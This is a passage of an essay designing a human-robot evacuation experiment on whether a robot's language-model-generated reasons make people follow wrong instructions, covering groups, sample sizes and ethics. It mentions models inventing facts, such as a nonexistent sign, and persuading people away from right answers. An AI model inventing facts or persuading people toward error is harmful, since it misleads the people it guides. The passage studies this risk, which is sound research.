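Reasons of this kind can also do harm. Smoke or a crowd can hide a real sign, and people who can't find it may then reject a correct instruction, which lowers R. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, point out that visual explanations may not work for people with visual impairments, and recommend that robots choose between speech, text, pictures and gestures to suit the person. They also suggest that elaborate explanations may work less well when people are upset or mentally overloaded, although they ran no experiment.

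The language model would also need information about what the listener can see from where she stands. With only a route and general information about office buildings, it may mention a sign that isn't there. That error is less dangerous than falsely reporting smoke behind a closed door, because an employee who looks for the sign and sees a bare wall has a reason to doubt the robot before she reaches the stairs.

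## What experiment would answer the question?

The experiment would put people in a real corridor with a robot that is sometimes wrong, and randomly decide whether the robot gives a reason for its guidance. Nobody has run that experiment. Wang and colleagues describe current research on robots with language models as "largely exploratory", with set-ups and measures that vary widely, so pooling the existing studies wouldn't answer the question. Physical evacuation studies are also rare. When Alan Wagner, who worked on the staged fire, wrote *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), he knew of only one experiment outside his own research that had tested a physical robot's guidance on evacuees, and about 12 percent of those evacuees followed it.

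The missing evidence includes:

- W for a physical robot that gives wrong safety instructions, with and without a reason, and R for the same robot when it is right
- the same figures for a screen in the same place
- a fluent reason compared with a clumsy version of the same reason
- how often people look for themselves before acting on a spoken reason during an alarm
- whether a robot persuades more people when a language model answers them live than when it plays a prepared sentence

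### Eight groups in a corridor

Participants would come to an office floor one at a time for what they think is a reading task. A few minutes later, an alarm sounds. Each participant finds either a robot or a screen outside the door, which directs them to the west stairs or the east stairs. Harmless theatrical smoke fills one stairwell and is visible through a glass panel in its door. Staff wait behind both doors and end the trial when the participant reaches one. They toss a coin beforehand to choose which stairwell has the smoke, so that a habit of using one side isn't mistaken for following the guidance.

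Much of what this experiment needs already exists. Nayyar and colleagues fitted an office floor with smoke alarms that an experimenter could trigger, and BSI's *Fire safety engineering design of evacuation experiments* sets out a standard method for designing such studies.

The experiment varies whether the instruction comes from a robot or a screen, whether it includes a reason generated by a language model, and whether it is right. Combining these factors gives eight groups. Each person takes part only once, because the alarm would no longer be a surprise the second time.

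The language model's prompt includes the instruction and the fact that the alarm has sounded, but nothing about the stairwells. The prompt is the same whether the instruction is right or wrong, so the reason the model generates doesn't indicate which stairwell is safe. The robot and the screen should play the same audio. The robot should stand still, but if it points, the screen should show an arrow.

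*D* is the rise in W that a reason causes with the robot minus the rise it causes with the screen. If *D* is above zero, presence strengthens the effect. For example, if a reason raises W from 30 to 40 percent on the screen and from 30 to 55 percent with the robot, *D* is 15 points.

Researchers should commit in advance to measuring *D* in percentage points. Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with odds, and Uri Simonsohn explains on the statistics blog Data Colada that the sign of a difference between effects in such a model can mislead. For example, suppose a reason raises W from 30 to 40 percent on the screen and from 80 to 88 percent with the robot. The rise in percentage points is smaller with the robot (8 against 10), but the reason multiplies the odds of following by 1.8 with the robot and only 1.6 with the screen, so presence would appear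 to strengthen the effect in the model. Percentage points are the better choice here because they measure the change in the share of people who walk into the smoke.

Researchers also have to test *D* itself. According to Data Colada, people very often conclude that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other isn't. With 160 people per group, a rise from 30 to 42 percent with the robot would be significant (*p* ≈ 0.02), and a rise from 30 to 39 percent with the screen would not (*p* ≈ 0.09). But *D* would be only 3 points, with an interval from about −12 to 18.

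### Separating fluency from information

If a fluent reason raises W, the cause could be its polish, its claim about smoke, its form as a reason, or just the extra seconds of talking. Separating these takes more versions of the message, all following "Please take the west stairs":

| Version | Added words | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "I will repeat that: please take the west stairs." | Length |
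| Placebic reason | "This is because those are the stairs to take." | The form of a reason |
| Fluent reason | "The sensors in the east stairwell have detected smoke." | The claim about smoke |
| Halting reason | The same sentence, with pauses and false starts | Fluency |
| Hedged reason | "The sensors in the east stairwell may have detected smoke." | Expressed certainty |

The first three versions have nine words each. If the fluent reason raises W and the placebic one doesn't, people are responding to the claim. If the placebic reason raises W as much as the fluent one, and both raise it more than the repetition does, the form of an explanation is enough to raise W.

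The halting version makes the same claim as the fluent one, but less smoothly. The hedged version weakens the claim with "may have", so it could lower W even if fluency made no difference. Because the halting version also takes longer to say, the device could wait before speaking the fluent version, so that both messages end at the same moment. Some listeners may take the stumbles for a malfunction, so the researchers should ask about that afterwards.

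### A cue that competes with the robot

Nearly everyone followed the robot in Nayyar and colleagues' physical study, so the corridor needs something that draws people the other way. The aim is for about 30 percent of people to follow a wrong instruction that comes without an explanation.

An electronic sign over each stairwell door could show a green arrow if the stairs are safe and a red cross if they aren't. A sign works the same way for every participant, but people may overlook it, just as most overlooked the marked doorway in the staged fire.

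Other people are harder to overlook. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (2016), Kinateder and Warren set off an unannounced fire alarm while participants were matching pictures. Half of the 150 participants were in a real laboratory and half were in a virtual copy of it. Across both settings, 26 of 50 people walked to the exit when they were alone, 38 of 50 when a companion left, and 9 of 50 when a companion ignored the alarm. The companion was a single actor or animated figure, so one actor might be enough to compete with a robot.

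However, hearing the robot's reason may make an actor walk more or less confidently, and the actor would have to repeat the performance more than a thousand times. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* left crowds out of its simulated corridor because they would have confounded the effect of the robots. It makes sense to try the sign first and add an actor only if W for the bare instruction stays too high.

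The experiment should record both whether people check the stairwells and what they finally choose. A reason could raise W because people stop looking at the stairwells, or because they look and believe the robot anyway. Suppose 10 percent of the people who look follow a wrong instruction, compared with 80 percent of those who don't look. If a reason cuts the share who look from 60 to 40 percent, W rises from 38 to 52 percent, though neither group has become more trusting. The remedy would then be to get people to look. There is some evidence that AI advice reduces checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who could consult an AI about medical questions checked facts significantly less.

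Cameras can record head turns, pauses, the first direction someone takes and any later change of direction. Nayyar and Wagner already measure walking speed, distance from the robot and the delay between alarm and movement. In their earlier simulation, some people set off towards the robot's exit and then joined the crowd, which a record of final exits would miss. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which studies how people scrutinize chatbots' answers, treats checking as separate from both trust and reliance, and notes that private beliefs are largely missing from records of conversations. Camera footage has the same limit, because someone who glances at the glass panel may not notice the smoke. A short interview should therefore follow.

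### How many people it takes

By convention, a study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists (its power) and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't. For differences between percentages, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *S* / *d*²

where *d* is the difference to detect and *S* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the groups in the comparison.

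Detecting a rise in W from 30 to 45 percent on one device requires an *n* of about 160, because *S* is 0.21 + 0.2475 and *d* is 0.15. Detecting that a robot increases the rise from 10 points to 25 requires roughly twice that *n*, because *d* is still 0.15 but *S* now has four terms and comes to 0.9075. It also requires twice as many groups.

| Comparison | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
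| A reason raises W from 30% to 45% | 160 | 320 |
| A reason adds 10 points with a screen (30% to 40%) and 25 with a robot (30% to 55%) | 317 | about 1,270 |
| A reason adds 10 points with a screen and 17.5 with a robot | 1,269 | about 5,080 |
| W is 35% for a halting reason and 45% for a fluent one | 373 | about 750 |

Everyone counted in this table hears a wrong instruction. With another 100 people in each of the four groups that hear right instructions, the main experiment would measure R to within about 9 points and include nearly 1,700 people in total.

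The second row is also optimistic, since it applies only if presence makes a reason two and a half times as effective. Andrew Gelman assumes in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that a difference between two effects is half as large as the average effect. A study with 80 percent power to detect the average effect then has only 10 percent power to detect the difference. If it finds a significant difference, its estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

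Past physical studies have been much smaller. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the staged fire and its follow-ups involved 42 volunteers, and Nayyar and colleagues' study had 112. If researchers divided 112 people among the four wrong-instruction groups, they would have about a 13 percent chance of detecting a true *D* of 15 points. To be statistically significant, their estimate would have to be at least 35 points, more than twice the true value.

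Researchers seldom report power analyses. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) reviewed the proceedings of two robotics conferences and found 68 experiments with human participants. Five reported a power analysis, and only three had used one to plan the sample size.

People who ignore the alarm further increase the required sample size. If 40 percent stay in the room whatever the robot tells them and count as not following, a 15-point *D* among the rest falls to 9 points overall, and each group needs about 680 people. In the staged fire, only two people stayed behind, so visible smoke may keep most people from ignoring the alarm.

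The experiment would also take too long at a single university. Wagner advises finishing a staged emergency at a university within a few days and nights, before word spreads that the alarm is fake. At 20 people a day, testing 1,700 people would take 85 days. Ten universities working in parallel could finish in under two weeks, but they would need ten identical robots and ten similar corridors.

### Live or recorded speech

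A live language model is closer to the product that people worry about. It can answer "How do you know?", and in Jones and colleagues' experiments a live conversation led many more people to abandon right answers than a fixed hint did. But each participant would hear something different, and an ethics committee couldn't approve the words in advance. Vonschallen and colleagues' Pepper robot paused for about three seconds before replying and couldn't listen while it spoke. They also had to present the tasks in the same order every time because the model couldn't follow a more complex procedure.

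Recordings suit the main experiment better. The model could write 50 reasons in advance, so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually convincing sentence. The researchers could remove only those the committee rejects, since picking the most convincing would inflate the effect. They could then play each recording equally often through the robot and the screen. A short recording also fits Wagner's advice that evacuation robots should avoid lengthy explanations and question-and-answer sessions.

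Recordings may not be too artificial, since Jones and colleagues found that feedback changed people's reliance in the same pattern for fixed hints as for live conversations. But the size of the effect differed, so recordings may understate how much a talkative robot can persuade people. Researchers could follow up with a smaller live experiment and code each transcript for invented facts.

### Virtual smoke or real smoke

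Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) used virtual reality headsets partly because staging an emergency in person is a "daunting task" (*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*). The evidence on virtual reality is fairly encouraging for studies of how people choose between exits. Feng, Duives and Hoogendoorn found similar choices in a field experiment and on a smartphone-based headset (*Using virtual reality to study pedestrian exit choice behaviour during evacuations*).

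Kinateder and Warren's results are more mixed. In the real laboratory, 43 of 75 people walked to the exit, compared with 30 of 75 in the virtual one. People also reported less sense of risk in the virtual laboratory. A companion who left influenced people similarly in both settings, but one who ignored the alarm held people back less in virtual reality. That difference was probably detectable with only 25 people per group because the companion's influence was so large.

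Simulations have also given misleading results. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes, whereas participants in the staged fire did. Wagner says his group's attempts to confirm simulation results physically have had "mixed results".

More fundamentally, virtual reality can't settle the claim about presence, because a robot seen in a headset is an image on a screen, and comparing it with a virtual screen compares two images. Virtual reality can test whether reasons raise W, which competing cue works and where people look, but settling *D* requires a physical robot.

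Researchers could test a physical robot without staging a convincing fire, though. They could announce a drill, pay people for reaching the safe stairwell quickly, and not tell them whether the robot would be right. This would remove most of the fear, so the experiment wouldn't show how fear affects people's judgement.

### Deceiving and frightening people

The full experiment deceives participants about the alarm, the purpose of the study and which stairs are safe. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* explains that people given misleading information can't give fully informed consent. The University of Antwerp treats deception as an exception that researchers must justify. It requires them to explain the true purpose afterwards, and says participants should then be able to withdraw their data.

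The Technical University of Denmark's *Ethical Codex for evacuation experiments involving human beings* (Dederichs, 2014) requires approval from an ethics committee and lets participants withdraw at any time without giving a reason. After an unannounced evacuation, researchers must immediately get participants' consent to use their data. The code also requires researchers to tell participants the study's aim and method beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with a surprise alarm. A committee would have to decide whether describing the experiment as "a study of how people use buildings" tells participants enough.

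Wagner warns that a fake emergency could put people at risk if they panic, and an unconvincing one yields doubtful data. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg and Wagner (2025) did not deceive participants. Participants knew they would play the attacker in a virtual school shooting, could stop at any point with full pay, and received contact details for mental health services. Seven of 172 withdrew because of emotional discomfort. At that rate, about 50 of 1,270 people would withdraw, although playing a killer and fleeing a fire probably upset people in different ways. The dropouts could also bias *D* if more people quit in one group than another.

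Debriefing may upset people too, because some will learn that they chose a smoky route over a clear staircase. The researchers should tell them how common that choice is and correct the false claim about the other stairwell.

The ethical review should also consider sample size. Bartlett and colleagues point out that an experiment too small to reveal much still burdens its participants. That objection is stronger when the experiment frightens them. A pilot with twenty people to tune the sign may be justifiable, but frightening 112 people for a 13 percent chance of an answer is much harder to defend.

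### Results for and against

These invented results show how to read the main comparison:

| W on the screen, without and with a reason | W with the robot, without and with a reason | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 40% | 30% → 55% | Reasons increase overreliance, and presence strengthens the effect |
| 30% → 45% | 30% → 45% | Reasons increase overreliance, and presence adds nothing |
| 30% → 30% | 50% → 50% | People follow the robot more, but reasons don't matter |
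| 30% → 20% | 30% → 20% | Reasons help people catch mistakes |
| 30% → 40% | 92% → 97% | The cue was too weak to test the claim about presence |

The first row would support the whole claim if the interval for *D* stayed above zero and the halting reason raised W less than the fluent one. If both reasons raised W equally, fluency would not explain the effect, though a language model that invents good reasons would still be dangerous. The researchers should report R beside W, since a reason that raises W may raise R by more.

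Evidence against the claim has to be precise. With 317 people per group, an estimated *D* of zero would have an interval of about 10 points either way, which would rule out the 15-point effect but not one of 7 or 8 points. The same experiment would measure the average effect of a reason, across robot and screen, to within about 5 points. It could therefore provide stronger evidence against the claim that reasons raise W than against the claim that the robot's presence makes the effect worse.

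### Cheaper studies to run first

Vonschallen and colleagues could run the cheapest study without new participants by using their existing chat logs to compare the effects of invented and real facts.

The next experiment would use an online corridor with spoken messages. Testing the bare instruction and the five versions in the table on fluency, with 373 people each, would take about 2,240 participants. At the three dollars per person that Nayyar and colleagues paid, this would cost roughly 6,700 dollars before fees. The results would show whether fluency has a large enough effect to justify including a halting voice in the physical experiment. Zhang, Paes and colleagues note that immersive virtual reality takes a lot of resources and has rarely been compared systematically with ordinary screens, so repeating a few of the groups with headsets would be useful in its own right.

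Researchers could first test the effect of presence without staging an emergency. At a university open day, a robot or a screen could direct visitors to a lecture room, with or without giving a reason, and sometimes send them the long way round, past a sign that points the other way. A wrong instruction would add only a minute's walk, so researchers could recruit the 1,270 people without frightening anyone. A large *D* would justify the drill and perhaps the smoke. If *D* were close to zero, the case for frightening people would be weaker, although fear might still produce an effect that a minute's delay doesn't.
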